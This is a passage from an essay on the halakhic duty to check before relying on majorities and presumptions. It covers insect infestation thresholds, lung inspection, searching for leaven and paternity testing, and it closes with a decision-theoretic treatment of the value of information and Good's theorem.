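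The Rema adds that checking most of the fruit isn't enough. This comes from a responsum in which someone asked Rashba whether a person who checks some of his lentils, beans or olives and finds nothing can assume that the rest are clean. Rashba said no, and compared it to checking animals' lungs, where nobody skips an animal because the others were sound. The comparison isn't perfect. Beans from one sack grew and sat together, so a clean handful is better evidence about the rest of the sack than one healthy cow is about another.

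Din Online's *To Check or Not to Check* (2019) divides food into three classes:

| Class | Examples | Before eating | If someone cooked it unchecked and nobody can check it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely infested | Apples, bananas, cucumbers | No check | Permitted |
| Common minority | Apricots, dates | Check all of it | Permitted |
| Established as infested | Lettuce, summer cabbage | Check all of it | Forbidden |

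The rules for the lower two classes differ only after a mistake, and even then people must check whatever evidence is left. If someone bakes with unsifted flour and some is still in the bag, they must sift it, and if they find insects, the bread is forbidden. Dvir points out that several later authorities, including the Taz, also forbade food in the middle class if nobody could remove the insects.

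Karo says the cook did something wrong but still lets people eat the food, which is surprisingly lenient after the rule about lungs. Perhaps the difference is that the cook wanted a meal, while someone who throws away a lung has little reason to do so except to avoid inspecting it.

### How common is common?

For most of history, households decided what to check without using a percentage. In an earlier article, Dvir (2022) says the older test was based on experience. Teomim wrote that people must check a vegetable if they have found worms in it three times. He gave no time limit, but Dvir thinks he obviously meant within a short period, since otherwise almost any vegetable would eventually require checking.

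The Rivash (Rabbi Isaac ben Sheshet), a fourteenth-century authority, defined a common minority as something that happens regularly and "close to half" the time, in a responsum that Stein Hain translates. Hoffman describes two readings of "close to half". The usual one puts the threshold at about 49%. Rabbi Chaim Pinchas Scheinberg put it at 26%, reasoning that anything over a quarter is closer to a half than to nothing.

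The Rivash's own example was adhesions on the lung. Din Online estimates that about 20% of cattle today are definitely tereifa. Adhesions may be more common than that, because some are harmless. But if 20% is the right figure, lungs would fail the Rivash's test on either reading, and nobody concludes that people can stop inspecting them.

Many later authorities prefer 10%, which comes from the *Mishkenot Yaakov*'s combination of two passages from the Mishnah. In one, a man has set wine aside to cover his tithes, and Rabbi Judah requires him to check at three points in the year that it hasn't turned to vinegar. In the other, someone who buys a cellar of wine has to accept up to ten sour barrels in every hundred. Since about 10% of wine goes bad and people must check wine, 10% is a common minority.

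This argument has several problems. Sour wine may not be the same thing as vinegar. Cohen quotes a critic who argues that the 10% applies to wine in good storage, and that the wine in the other passage may have been kept badly. Rabbi Judah's three dates are also times when the weather changes, so the risk on those days was presumably higher than usual. Rabbi Shmuel Wosner, a leading Israeli authority who died in 2015, objected that even if all the figures are right, they show only that 10% is enough to require a check, and leave open whether 9% would be enough too.

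Most writers rely on a handbook by Rabbi Moshe Vaye, an Israeli expert on insects in food, for the views of recent authorities. Citing the handbook, Din Online reports that Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach set the threshold for checking at 10%, Rabbis Nissim Karelitz and Chaim Kanievsky at 5%, and Rabbi Yosef Shalom Elyashiv at 4%. Strict certifiers use 2% or 3%.

Some of these numbers are uncertain. Cohen and Hoffman both also cite Vaye for Elyashiv's view, but Cohen gives it as 5% and Hoffman as 7%, with a recommendation to be strict from 5%. Cohen reports only that Auerbach thought it "good" to take account of the 10% view, which doesn't sound like a ruling, and Hoffman isn't sure whether it was one. Elyashiv's threshold was almost certainly below 10%, but the difference between 4% and 5% is too uncertain to rely on.

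As Din Online explains Wosner's view, a minority is common if it regularly accompanies the majority, in the way that every herd has some animals with adhesions, but not if it turns up only by chance. Wosner didn't think a percentage was the right test, yet Cohen lists him under 5%. Cohen supports that figure with Rashba's remark that incompetent slaughterers are a "minority of a minority", even though people must question a slaughterer who is present. This gives the figure some support, but questioning a slaughterer takes very little effort, so it may not tell us much about how rare a problem must be before people can ignore it.

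Rabbi Pesach Eliyahu Falk, another expert on insects, used a simpler test, whether finding an insect would be a great surprise. Scheinberg agreed with him. This test seems closest to how people think about food, and Din Online notes that it fits the Israeli custom of sifting flour and checking rice despite low rates of infestation. Its drawback is that people differ in what surprises them.

Hoffman applies these tests to quinoa, after American certifiers warned that they were finding insects in it. An expert told him that 20% to 30% of what he had examined was infested. The 10% and 5% thresholds both require checking at that rate, and so does Falk's test, since the problem was well known by then. The usual reading of the Rivash doesn't. Hoffman thinks Wosner wouldn't have required it either, presumably because the insects came from poor storage and not from the crop. If that is right, Wosner's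 test would require people to check a food where 4% is regularly infested but not one where 25% is infested by accident, which is hard to defend if the aim is to avoid eating insects.

Hoffman himself advises against eating unchecked quinoa. Sephardic authorities are more likely to follow the Rivash. Cohen cites a scholar who argued that later authorities can't overrule a medieval one, especially when they don't mention him, as is the case with the *Mishkenot Yaakov* and Wosner.

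### When three insects turn up

Finding worms in a food can also end the presumption that it is free of them. In Sefaria's text of section 84, Karo rules that someone who cooks fruit without checking it and then finds a few worms in the pot may throw them out and eat the rest. He then cites an opinion that this applies only to one or two worms, and that if the person finds three or four, everything is forbidden. The Rema limits this prohibition to food that can't be strained. All Daf's *Three Insects Found in Food* explains that people may strain the soup and scrub firm vegetables such as potatoes, but should discard soft ones.

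Food that is normally clean is also classed as having an established infestation if three insects are found in it, as Yeshivat Har Etzion explains.

Karo's phrase "three or four" insects puzzled later readers, because if three are enough, there is no reason to mention four. OU Kosher's *Multiple Insects Found in Food* cites the *Minchat Yaakov*'s answer that the number depends on the size of the pot. An ordinary pot of soup is forbidden if three insects are found in it, but a very large pot is forbidden only if there are four. Rabbi Yisroel Belsky, an American authority, extended this reasoning to a reservoir. Nobody would forbid billions of gallons of water over three insects, he argued, because anyone who checks enough of it will eventually find three.

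A numerical example illustrates Belsky's point. Suppose one carrot in a thousand has a larva in it, independently of the others. Someone who buys ten carrots has about one chance in eight million of getting at least three bad ones. If that happens, the batch is almost certainly not ordinary. A hotel that buys ten thousand carrots should expect about ten bad ones and will get at least three 99.7% of the time, so finding three gives it no reason to think the batch is unusual.

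The chances aren't actually independent, because insects breed and spread through a container. So after finding three, there is good reason to worry about the rest of a small pot, and the hotel also has reason to notice if all three carrots came from the same crate.

The code doesn't define a batch, so recent authorities have had to define it. Din Online reports that Elyashiv defined it as the amount people usually buy and use at one time, so a hotel has to inspect far more than a family does. Auerbach defined it by the food itself, so if a head of lettuce has three insects, people must check the whole head, even if they are eating only a few leaves.

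### One peanut or five

The same difficulty affects the percentages. A listener commenting on a lecture on YUTorah, a website of recorded classes, asked about a case where one peanut in fifty is infested. Does someone who wants to eat one peanut have to check it? What about someone who wants to eat five, which the listener treated as a one-in-ten chance of infestation?

If each peanut's chance of infestation is independent of the others, a handful of five has about a 9.6% chance of containing at least one infested peanut, slightly less than one in ten. Each peanut has a 98% chance of being clean, so the chance that all five are clean is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. The listener's 10% comes from the average number of infested peanuts per handful, 0.1, which is slightly higher than 9.6% because some handfuls contain more than one.

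So five peanuts fall just short of the *Mishkenot Yaakov*'s threshold, and six exceed it. The table gives the smallest number of peanuts that reaches each threshold.

| Threshold | Held by | Peanuts needed | Chance of at least one infested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Elyashiv, according to Din Online | 3 | 5.9% |
| 5% | Karelitz and Kanievsky | 3 | 5.9% |
| 10% | *Mishkenot Yaakov*; Auerbach, at least as advice | 6 | 11.4% |
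| 26% | Scheinberg's reading of the Rivash | 15 | 26.1% |
| 49% | The usual reading of the Rivash | 34 | 49.7% |

Under all of these opinions, a person may eat a single peanut without checking it but must check a bag of 200, which has a 98% chance of containing an infested peanut. Checking becomes required at three peanuts under a 5% threshold and at thirty-four under a 49% threshold. The choice between these thresholds matters less here than whether one counts by the peanut or by the bag.

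Counting infestation per peanut also lets the risk build up over time, as it does with fringes. Someone who ate one peanut a day would never have to check, but would have a 99.9% chance of eating an infested one within a year.

Some authorities chose a unit. For large items the choice is fairly natural, and Gissinger reports that Auerbach counted by the item, so people must check lettuce if one head in ten has insects. Elyashiv, according to Hoffman, used the amount people generally buy, or the usual portion when someone is already eating. On that view, our listener should ask how many peanuts people normally eat at once, even if he wants only one. This stops people from avoiding the duty by taking smaller bites, but it makes the rule depend on how manufacturers package their food.

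In *A Common Minority*, an exchange on Abraham's website, a reader asked whether to count grains of rice, household bags or large sacks when judging how common insects are. Abraham answered that he had no criterion, and that what matters is whether finding insects is rare. He suggested that if someone checks five bags from the same production line and finds no insects, they are clearly not common in that type.

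Five bags is a small sample. If one bag in ten were infested, all five would still be clean 59% of the time, and if one in twenty were, 77% of the time. If half were infested, all five would be clean only 3% of the time. Abraham's test is therefore good enough for someone who follows the Rivash, but someone who follows the *Mishkenot Yaakov* can't use it to decide whether to check.

Cohen's teacher held that the rate of infestation should be measured after an initial rinse, when the food reaches the home. If people counted insects in the field, they would have to check every potato. In an earlier article, Dvir leaves open whether a clean sample from a field exempts that field, and whether, if insects breed in only some warehouses, a customer should go by the national average or by the warehouse that supplied the shop. He prefers to recommend a practical check for any food in which people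 sometimes find insects, whatever the exact rate. This is probably the best advice for someone in a kitchen, though Dvir concedes that one could argue about whether the law requires it.

### When a food changes class

Even if everyone agreed on a threshold and a unit, whether a particular food must be checked could change over time. The clearest example is cabbage, which earlier authorities assumed was infested. In the United States, farmers sprayed it so heavily that Feinstein wrote that people could assume it was free of insects. Din Online reports Vaye's view that this was true in Feinstein's lifetime, but that farmers now use less pesticide and ordinary American cabbage is infested again. Gissinger blames bans on DDT and other strong pesticides, and adds that many insects have become resistant to the milder ones.

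Infestation rates in figs have varied even more. Under the Mishnah, a buyer accepts ten wormy figs in a hundred, which is exactly the *Mishkenot Yaakov*'s threshold. Din Online gives a modern rate of 90%, though the rate varies by region. The Shach held that no real doubt remains at such a high rate. The Taz thought the small chance of a clean fig was still a doubt, which could combine with another, such as whether cooking had destroyed the insect, to make a double doubt.

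A food can also change class because people inspect it more closely. Yeshivat Har Bracha's *The Controversy over Tiny Insects* points out that until about fifty years ago, observant Jews sifted flour through sieves with roughly 30 holes to the inch, while strict authorities today require 70. The old sieves let tiny insects through, so nobody counted them. Har Bracha takes the lenient view that tiny insects usually don't amount to a common minority, and that people don't have to find what ordinary eyesight misses. But it recognises a strong opposing argument that better tools have made people aware of insects they used to miss, and that people who have such tools should use them.

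According to *Laws re: Bugs in Fruits & Vegetables*, a guide on kashrut.org, someone who travels to a place where nobody has researched the local produce doesn't have to check it for insects. The duty begins only when reliable research has found that insects are common there and the traveller knows about it. This rule fits badly with the older maxim that a doubt arising from ignorance is not a doubt, because the traveller could often find out how common the insects are by cutting open a few vegetables or asking someone who cooks there.

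## When checking may be skipped or should not be done

Even authorities who accept a duty to check excuse people from checks that take too much work or would do more damage than the mistake they might prevent. The traveller can cut open a few vegetables in a minute or two, but some checks take a day's work. The authorities disagree about how much work or damage is enough to excuse someone from checking.

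### Effort and expense

A tenant whose landlord has gone abroad can't ask him whether he searched the house, but he can still take a candle and search it himself. According to Taragin, some medieval authorities, including the Maharam Chalava in fourteenth-century Spain, required him to do so. They treated searching like any other way of finding out, so the tenant should not rely on what most landlords do when he can search the house himself. Others did not require it, presumably because searching a house is real work.

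The lenient view fits the Talmud better, since the rabbis would hardly have debated whether the house counts as searched if the tenant had to search it anyway.

Taragin thinks the strict view fits a duty to take care, while the lenient view fits the idea that a doubt disappears only when the answer is easy to get. But people usually decide how much care is reasonable partly by how burdensome it is, so a duty to take care could also require checking only when it is easy.

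A ruling by the Netanya Regional Rabbinical Court in Israel, about an applicant's Jewish status, collects later cases about how much effort a person must make to check. Under Jewish law, a childless widow whose husband left a brother may marry only that brother unless he releases her. In one case, such a widow heard of a brother in a distant place. The Chatam Sofer ruled that she had to look into it if she could do so easily, but that she could rely on the presumption if checking meant great trouble and expense.

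He compared the duty to check with the rule about food that is forbidden only for now, such as an egg laid on a festival. The rabbis were strict even when it was doubtful whether the egg had been laid that day, because its owner could wait a day and eat it without any doubt. On this reasoning, people should resolve a doubt when that is easy, but the comparison does not require them to make an expensive journey to do so.

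Sometimes checking requires only a short wait. Someone who slaughters a wild animal says a blessing over the slaughter and another over covering the blood. The Shach explained that the slaughterer can't see the lung before the cut, so he relies on the majority and says the first blessing. Covering the blood can wait, so he has to inspect the lung before he says the second.

Authorities have also disagreed about whether small efforts are required. The Bach did not require anyone to run after an unknown slaughterer who had just left, and the Shach disagreed. Teomim thought they differed only about a slaughterer who was easy to catch. A husband who doesn't know whether his wife has immersed in the ritual bath since her last period may resume relations without asking her if she has had enough time to immerse. One commentary explained that asking counts as trouble, but the *Aruch HaShulchan* did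 not accept this. The court lists the case under the question of whether a man has to wake his wife to find out, which makes the commentary's explanation a little easier to understand.

Effort doesn't explain every exemption. A man of priestly descent may not be under the same roof as a corpse, so a priest's pregnant wife might want to know whether she is carrying a boy before she enters a building with a corpse in it. Rabbi Menashe Klein, in his responsa *Mishneh Halachot*, ruled that she does not need an ultrasound scan, because nobody has a duty to use tests invented in our time. A scan is hardly more trouble than searching a house. Feinstein, however, concluded that people should take doctors' views into account when deciding the moment of death. The Netanya court suggests distinguishing scientific theories from tests that simply establish a fact, but an ultrasound scan seems to be the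 second kind, so the distinction doesn't support Klein's ruling.

### A murder victim's body

The discussion of majorities in Chullin includes a check with a very different drawback. Rav Kahana's proof was that courts execute murderers even though the victim might have been a tereifa. In Sefaria's text, the rabbis consider whether the court could examine the body. The first objection is that this would disfigure it, and the reply is that the court should do so because a man's life is at stake.

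The rabbis do not dispute this reply, and reject the examination only because the sword may have destroyed the evidence. So they seem to assume that a court would have to examine the corpse, though this is normally unacceptable, if doing so could save the accused, but would not have to if the examination couldn't settle the matter.

This is the clearest case in the Talmudic sources of weighing the drawbacks of a check against what depends on it. However, it is only a step in an argument, introduced with "if you would say", and a person's life is at stake. The widow in the Chatam Sofer's case also faced a serious prohibition, yet the expense of checking was enough to excuse her. Perhaps a court about to execute someone has to be surer than a person deciding about her own marriage, but neither text specifies how high the stakes must be before a check is required.

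### The weasel

According to the Mishnah's chapter on the search for leaven, a household that has finished searching need not suspect that a weasel has dragged in bread from next door. In Barclay's 1878 translation, *The Talmud*, the reason given is that people would then also have to suspect that it had gone from court to court and from city to city, and "there is no end to the matter".

The second search is excused because the weasel could come back an hour later, and there would then be just as much reason for a third. The exemption isn't based on effort, since the second search of a house takes no more work than the first. To remove the worry, every household in the city would have to search at the same moment, and so would every household in the next city.

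The next paragraph of the Mishnah does require people to take the simple precaution of hiding any leaven they keep after the search, so that they won't need to search again.

Authorities also worry less about a weasel nobody has seen than about a mouse seen carrying food into a searched house. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Safek Safeika (II)*, the Ra'avad's comments on the Rif already contain the Ra'ah's argument that a new doubt about leaven calls for a new search. Yakovson, however, reports that the Ra'avad argued for leniency. The Ra'avad made an exception to the requirement of a new search when a rodent had brought in a piece of food some time ago, because the food might not have been leaven, and if it was, the rodent might have eaten it.

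The Shach gave a similar explanation of a rule about fish. The Rema banned buying kosher fish salted in a barrel with non-kosher fish, but buyers do not have to search a barrel for non-kosher fish. According to the Netanya court, the Shach's reason was that nothing suggests a problem, so there is no doubt to settle by presuming that a barrel is fine because most are.

That account can't be complete, since people have to open dates even when nothing suggests that a particular date has worms. It probably applies only to problems that are both unsuspected and uncommon.

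### Double doubts

The Ra'avad's rodent is a case of double doubt. Authorities disagree about whether people must check in such cases when one of the doubts would be easy to settle.

The main example is in section 110 of *Yoreh De'ah*. Someone slaughters a bird and finds a broken wing. If the wing broke while the bird was alive, it may have pierced the lung, which would make the bird a tereifa. But the wing may have broken after the slaughter, and even if it broke earlier, the lung may be intact. The Rema permits the bird, although anyone could open it and look at the lung. *Semicha-Taaruvos-Chapter 110*, an English digest of the section, reports that the Shach advised people to check when they could do so without a loss.

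The Rema knew of a much stricter opinion, Joseph Colon's ruling that a bird with a broken wing is a tereifa if nobody knows whether the wing broke before or after the slaughter. He cites it in his earlier commentary, *Darkhei Moshe, Yoreh De'ah* (on Sefaria), after citing a handbook that uses the double doubt to permit a bird with a dislocated wing.

Rarity can't be the reason for the Rema's leniency. If each doubt is 50-50 and the two are independent, the chance that the bird is a tereifa is 25%, well above the 10% at which many authorities require people to check food for insects.

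Itim LaTorah, an online school of Jewish law, attributes one explanation of double doubts to Rashba. The first doubt makes the chances even, and the second tips them towards permission, so a double doubt works like a majority. If this explanation is right, the usual duty to check should apply to double doubts too, and the Shach's advice makes sense.

Yeshivat Har Etzion prefers the view that a double doubt is not legally a doubt at all. Its evidence includes a ruling by Rabbeinu Tam that, in a case of double doubt, people may eat even food that would be forbidden only temporarily. If they don't have to wait a day for the food to become permitted, it would be odd to make them open a bird to check it.

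Rabbi Yechezkel Landau, an eighteenth-century authority in Prague, narrowed the Shach's advice. He required a check only if it would settle every doubt and the thing was last known to be forbidden. The first condition is awkward to apply to the bird, because whether the check settles every doubt depends on what the person finds. An intact lung would settle the matter, but a pierced one would not, since the wing may have broken and pierced it after the slaughter.

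### Doubts about rabbinic law

A single doubt about a rabbinic rule normally gets a lenient answer too, but it may not when asking someone would settle the doubt. In Abraham's *Doubts in Jewish Law and the Requirement of a Kosher Certificate*, a reader asks about buying vegetables from a shop without a certificate. The seller may not have set aside the tithes, but many authorities consider tithing today a rabbinic duty. The reader also asks whether a guest in a secular home must ask where the host bought the fruit.

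Rabbi Yitzhak Yosef, in a book on the rules of doubt, allows people to be lenient without first trying to settle the doubt. If they can settle it just by asking, he considers asking proper but not strictly required.

The reader reconstructs an argument from double doubts for why people need not check doubts about rabbinic rules. People do not have to check a double doubt about biblical law. On Maimonides' view, only the rabbis forbid a single doubt about biblical law, so the second of the two doubts is a doubt about a rabbinic rule. If that doubt needs no check, other doubts about rabbinic rules need none either.

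The reader also objected that checking usually settles only one half of a double doubt, while asking the greengrocer could settle the whole question. Abraham adds that many authorities would not accept the step from a double doubt to a rabbinic doubt. He calls Yosef's position baseless and says that Yosef's cases involve a majority or a presumption, either of which already permits the food.

Abraham's own argument uses the same comparison with the egg as the Chatam Sofer's. If the rabbis made the egg's owner wait a day, they would surely not permit doubtful fruit to someone who could ask about it. This is a decent argument, but the owner of the egg learns nothing by waiting. The egg becomes permitted after a day no matter when the hen laid it, whereas the greengrocer, if asked, might say that he hasn't tithed.

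The Netanya court notes that Teomim excused people from checking the fringes on a silk garment because silk needs fringes only by rabbinic law, but elsewhere he required checking in cases of doubt about rabbinic law. The court suggests he may have distinguished between rules the rabbis invented and rules with a biblical root. The search for leaven might belong to the second kind, which would explain why the tenant has to ask.

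On this evidence, Abraham has the better case where a person only has to ask. Even Yosef would rather that people asked.

### A loss that comes from the answer

The Shach's advice to check a double doubt did not apply if checking caused a loss. This could mean a loss from the check itself, such as a day's work. Itim LaTorah infers from one of Landau's rulings that it means the loss a bad result would cause. Landau excused a woman who bled during intercourse from an examination because she could never marry again if the result was bad.

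Landau's exemption makes sense only for a loss much worse than having to throw food away. If every bad result counted as a loss, nobody would ever have to check anything. The purpose of checking a lung, for example, is to find any hole, and a customer who finds one loses the meat.

The rabbis of the Talmud faced losses of that kind when they investigated families. A *mamzer* is a child of adultery by a married woman, or of incest, and may not marry most other Jews. Children inherit the status, so one discovery could affect many innocent people.

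Hadran's *Kiddushin 71* has the main discussion. Babylonian Jews claimed the purest ancestry, and scholars in the Land of Israel wanted to reverse the ranking. Before telling them that the Babylonians were right, Rabbi Pinchas arranged for his servants to carry him out on a stretcher and run. The scholars failed to catch him and went back to investigating families until they "reached danger" and stopped. Rashi took this to mean that they had found flaws in the ancestry of powerful families who might kill them. My Jewish Learning's *Kiddushin 71* also mentions that they may have been about to disprove the purity they had hoped to establish.

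Rabbi Yochanan swore that he could name a flawed family but would not, because some of the greatest people of the generation belonged to it. The Talmud connects this with Rabbi Yitzchak's rule that once a family has mixed in, it stays mixed in.

Rabbi Yochanan followed this policy even though he knew the answer, which he kept from others. Once every seven years, or twice according to some, the sages told their children and students the name of one such family so that they could avoid marrying into it, while everyone else went on marrying without the information.

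According to Dafyomi.co.il, the rule covers only families whose flaw was unknown when they married into others. Anyone who knows of a flaw must reveal it before anyone from the family marries into an unflawed one. After that, they must not publicise it, but they may tell discreet people, and the Rema approved of this.

The reason for the rule affects how much the silence conceals. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Iyun in Kiddushin*, Maimonides held that such a family is legally fit once nobody can identify the flaw, which would leave nothing to find. Rashi thought the rule was about the messianic age, when God will not reject these families even though he knows which are flawed. The Ran, citing the Ramban, argued that people may marry into them today as well, because the law will be the same then as it is now.

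The rabbis were stricter about new marriages than existing ones. They required an investigation before anyone married into a family of unknown status from the Land of Israel, but they did not make a man divorce a wife he already had.

Too much caution could also do harm. Rav Yehuda left his grown son unmarried because he could not be sure of any family's ancestry. Ulla, a visiting scholar, asked how Rav Yehuda could be sure of his own. Ulla suggested watching two people quarrel and choosing the family of whoever went quiet first. This test let the son marry, though it shows almost nothing about ancestry.

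### Paternity tests

The *Shulchan Aruch*, quoted in Sefaria's *Halakhic Status of the Mamzer*, does not treat a woman's children as suspect even if the whole town says she has been unfaithful. This is because most of a married woman's relations are with her husband. Rav Mari used this majority in Chullin, at a time when nobody could check who a child's father was, but a laboratory can now do so.

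In practice, Israeli courts avoid DNA tests, even though a duty to check whatever can be checked would require one for every such rumour. Any genetic test of parenthood requires a Family Court order, according to family-laws.co.il's *Knowledge Base*. Shaltiel (2022), a lawyer writing on the same site, says that courts will "almost certainly" not order one if the mother is married to a Jewish man, for fear of making the child a mamzer. Decker, in *Denial of paternity based on DNA testing?*, adds that a husband generally can't use such a test to deny that he is the father, though he could in many Western countries.

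Israel National News describes a woman who divorced, married her lover and then announced that he was her daughter's father. A family court in Rishon LeZion refused to order a paternity test because the girl would suffer if her mother was right. The mother appealed to the district court, which ordered the test. The newspaper *Maariv* reported that this was the first time a court had done so in such a case. These are civil courts, but their findings matter to rabbis because Jews in Israel can marry only under religious law.

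Rabbis differ over what a DNA test can prove. The Jerusalem Post reports that Wosner did not think it strong enough to declare anyone a mamzer or convict a criminal, but accepted it in inheritance cases without rival claims. He also accepted it in some cases of women who could not remarry without proof that their husbands were dead. Rabbi Avraham Shapira rejected DNA evidence altogether. Auerbach allowed it for identifying babies mixed up in a hospital, and for establishing paternity if scientists universally accepted it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, rabbinical judges used DNA with other evidence to allow victims' wives to remarry.

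Wosner reasonably asks for more proof when the result would hurt someone, but the test is equally accurate whether or not it would. His position is therefore easier to defend as a policy about harm than as a view about evidence. An older objection to testing was based on a Talmudic statement that a child's blood comes from the mother. *Establishing Paternity by Means of Blood Type Testing in Jewish Law* discusses rabbinical courts that weighed blood tests against this statement.

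The duty to reveal a flaw before a marriage gives parents a strong reason not to test for one. A mother who only suspects a flaw in her daughter can let her marry, relying on the fact that most people don't have it. If a laboratory report confirms the flaw, she may have to tell the groom. When she doesn't test, he bears the risk without having had a say in the decision.

Rabbinical courts investigate whether people are Jewish, but The Jerusalem Post's *Supreme Rabbinical Court rules out DNA tests for Jewish status* reports that the highest of them ruled out DNA tests in two such cases. The Netanya court considered a possible adoption in an applicant's family. It agreed that courts normally have no reason to question who someone's parents are. But this case involved a late birth, a story of fertility treatment at a time when it almost never worked, and a family from the Soviet Union, where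 adoption was widespread. Given these warning signs, the court saw no presumption left to rely on, so the inability to check did not help the applicant.

### The slaughterer who was told not to look

Klass tells of a Jewish owner of animals who offered an observant slaughterer a job. The owner found the rules about defects too complicated. The slaughterer's long beard was enough for the owner, who would eat an animal even if it turned out to be a tereifa. Should the slaughterer inspect the lungs?

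Rabbi Tzvi Pesach Frank, a twentieth-century authority in Jerusalem, told the slaughterer not to inspect the animal. Since most animals are sound, the owner could eat uninspected meat and break only the rabbinic rule requiring inspection. If the slaughterer inspected the animal and found a fatal defect, the owner would knowingly eat meat that biblical law forbids. Frank cited a principle that a person may sometimes commit a small sin to save someone else from a greater one. He added that the slaughterer wasn't really sinning, since he was only asked to refrain from inspecting, and the duty to inspect falls on whoever eats the meat.

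Rabbi Eliezer Waldenberg, a rabbinical judge and author of the responsa *Tzitz Eliezer*, rejected this. The principle applies only when the greater sin is otherwise certain, but any given animal is probably sound. It also applies only if it keeps the other person entirely free of sin, but this owner would still be eating uninspected meat.

Suppose an inspection would find a fatal defect in one animal in five. If the slaughterer inspects a hundred animals, the owner still eats twenty that biblical law forbids. If he inspects none, the owner breaks the rabbinic rule with all hundred. Frank preferred not to inspect, because he considered a hundred smaller sins better than twenty greater ones.

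Waldenberg's point about certainty is right for one animal but not for a job of twenty, where the same rate gives about a 99% chance that at least one is defective. His other objection is stronger, because Frank's advice does leave the owner sinning every time. Whether that rules out Frank's advice depends on whether the principle is to avoid sin altogether or to reduce it.

Frank's argument also holds only if everyone who eats the meat is as indifferent as the owner. If even one customer would refuse a tereifa when told about it, inspecting the lung could keep that customer from eating one.

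Rashba objected to a diner who avoids looking at the lung in front of him so that he can eat. Frank's slaughterer also seems to avoid looking, but he gains nothing from not knowing, and looking would not stop the owner from eating the meat.

The reason a check was not done can count as evidence. The Netanya court remarks that a slaughterer who refuses to show his knife gives people grounds to suspect the knife. The Rivash ruled that if there is already a reason to doubt a slaughterer's skill and he prevents anyone from testing him, people should not eat his meat.

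The tenant with an absent landlord and the buyer of an ordinary barrel of fish are different, because neither is avoiding a readily available answer. The mother who decides against a paternity test is harder to classify. She may have good reason to suspect the truth, and she avoids confirming it because she wants her daughter to be able to marry. Her case differs from that of Rashba's diner mainly in the size of the loss and in who would bear it, since it would fall on a child.

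## When a question is worth its cost: the value of information

Teomim excused people from checks that take real trouble, and the Chatam Sofer excused a widow from an expensive inquiry, but neither gave a figure for how much trouble or expense was enough. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to work this out. One estimates how much the check would improve one's choices and compares that with the trouble and expense of checking. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information.

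### A worked example

Suppose a customer can buy a chicken from a slaughterer whose training is unknown. The customer counts eating the chicken as a loss of 100 if the slaughterer is incompetent, and going without chicken as a loss of 20. Halakha doesn't put numbers on sins, so these figures only show how the calculation works.

If there is a 10% chance that the slaughterer is incompetent, the average loss from buying the chicken is 10. The loss from going without is 20, so a customer who can't check should buy it. Now suppose the customer can question the slaughterer and will always learn the truth. One time in ten, the customer goes without chicken and loses 20 instead of 100. The average loss falls from 10 to 2, so asking is worth 8. The customer should ask if the time, effort and embarrassment come to less than that.

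If p is the chance of error, H the harm from acting wrongly and F the loss from not acting, a perfect check saves p(H − F) on average for someone who would otherwise act. If 2% of slaughterers are incompetent and H − F is 80, the check saves 1.6 on average.

Real checks are imperfect. Suppose the questions expose 80% of incompetent slaughterers but fail 5% of competent ones. At a 10% rate of incompetence, the customer gets 80% of the saving, or 6.4. But 4.5% of the time the customer gives up a good chicken, an average loss of 0.9, so the questions are worth 5.5.

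| Chance of incompetence | Best choice without asking | Value of a perfect check | Value of the fallible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Buy | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2% | Buy | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 10% | Buy | 8 | 5.5 |
| 20% | Either | 16 | 12 |
| 50% | Go without | 10 | 1.5 |

Checking is worth most at 20%, where the customer has no reason to prefer either choice. Above 20%, the customer would go without the chicken anyway, so a check helps only if it shows that the chicken is good.

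When 1% of slaughterers are incompetent, the fallible check is worthless even if it's free, because the customer would buy the chicken whatever the result. A slaughterer who fails the questions still has only a 14% chance of being incompetent, and the customer would accept anything up to 20%. With these numbers, the check is worthless whenever fewer than about 1.5% of slaughterers are incompetent.

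The calculation also gives a simple reason why Karo requires a test only while the slaughterer is present. Once he has left, testing him would be just as useful but would take more effort. This explanation fits Taragin's suggestion that the duty is a demand for care, and it doesn't require a theory about whether the customer is legally in doubt.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person can never expect to lose by making a free check. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a racehorse called Eclipse. A bettor can estimate the horse's chances from the fact that a champion jockey will ride it, or from everything known about the race. On one theory of probability, both estimates are correct relative to the evidence they use. Ayer asked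 why, in that case, it is better to bet on the estimate that uses more evidence.

Good proved that the better-informed bet has an expected payoff at least as high as the less-informed one. The proof is short, and the fallible check illustrates it. If 10% of slaughterers are incompetent, a slaughterer has a 12.5% chance of failing the questions. The table divides the average loss from each choice into the part that arises when the slaughterer passes and the part that arises when he fails.

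| Choice | Loss from cases where he fails | Loss from cases where he passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Go without | 2.5 | 17.5 | 20 |

A customer who doesn't ask has to pick one row, and the better row costs 10. A customer who asks can pick the smaller number in each column, which costs 2.5 + 2 = 4.5. Picking column by column can never cost more than picking one row, because the customer can still pick the same row in both columns. If the same row is better in both columns, the check is worth nothing.

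In symbols, let f(j, k) be the part of act j's expected utility (its average value to the person choosing) that comes from cases where the check gives result k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side is the value of checking and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two formulas differ only in the order of two operations.

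Others had reached the result earlier. Torsell points to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published a version in 1931. Her example was a playing card lying face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3 in 13, but if its back is marked and only a fifth of marked cards are court cards, the chance is 1 in 5. Hosiasson showed that someone who bets repeatedly can expect to win at least as much when using the fuller description. The Gestapo murdered her in 1942, and later writers largely overlooked her argument. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had also sketched a proof, in a two-page note that Skyrms found in an archive in 1986.

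Pettigrew writes in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024) that Hosiasson's result is also more general than Good's theorem. If two checks require the same resources and one would reveal everything the other would and more, the more informative check is never the worse choice.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about averages, so a check can still turn out badly even when the evidence is true and used properly. Pettigrew imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so this person plans to stay in. Then they learn that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so they go out, find that it is windy and end up with 6 instead of the 8 they would have had without checking.

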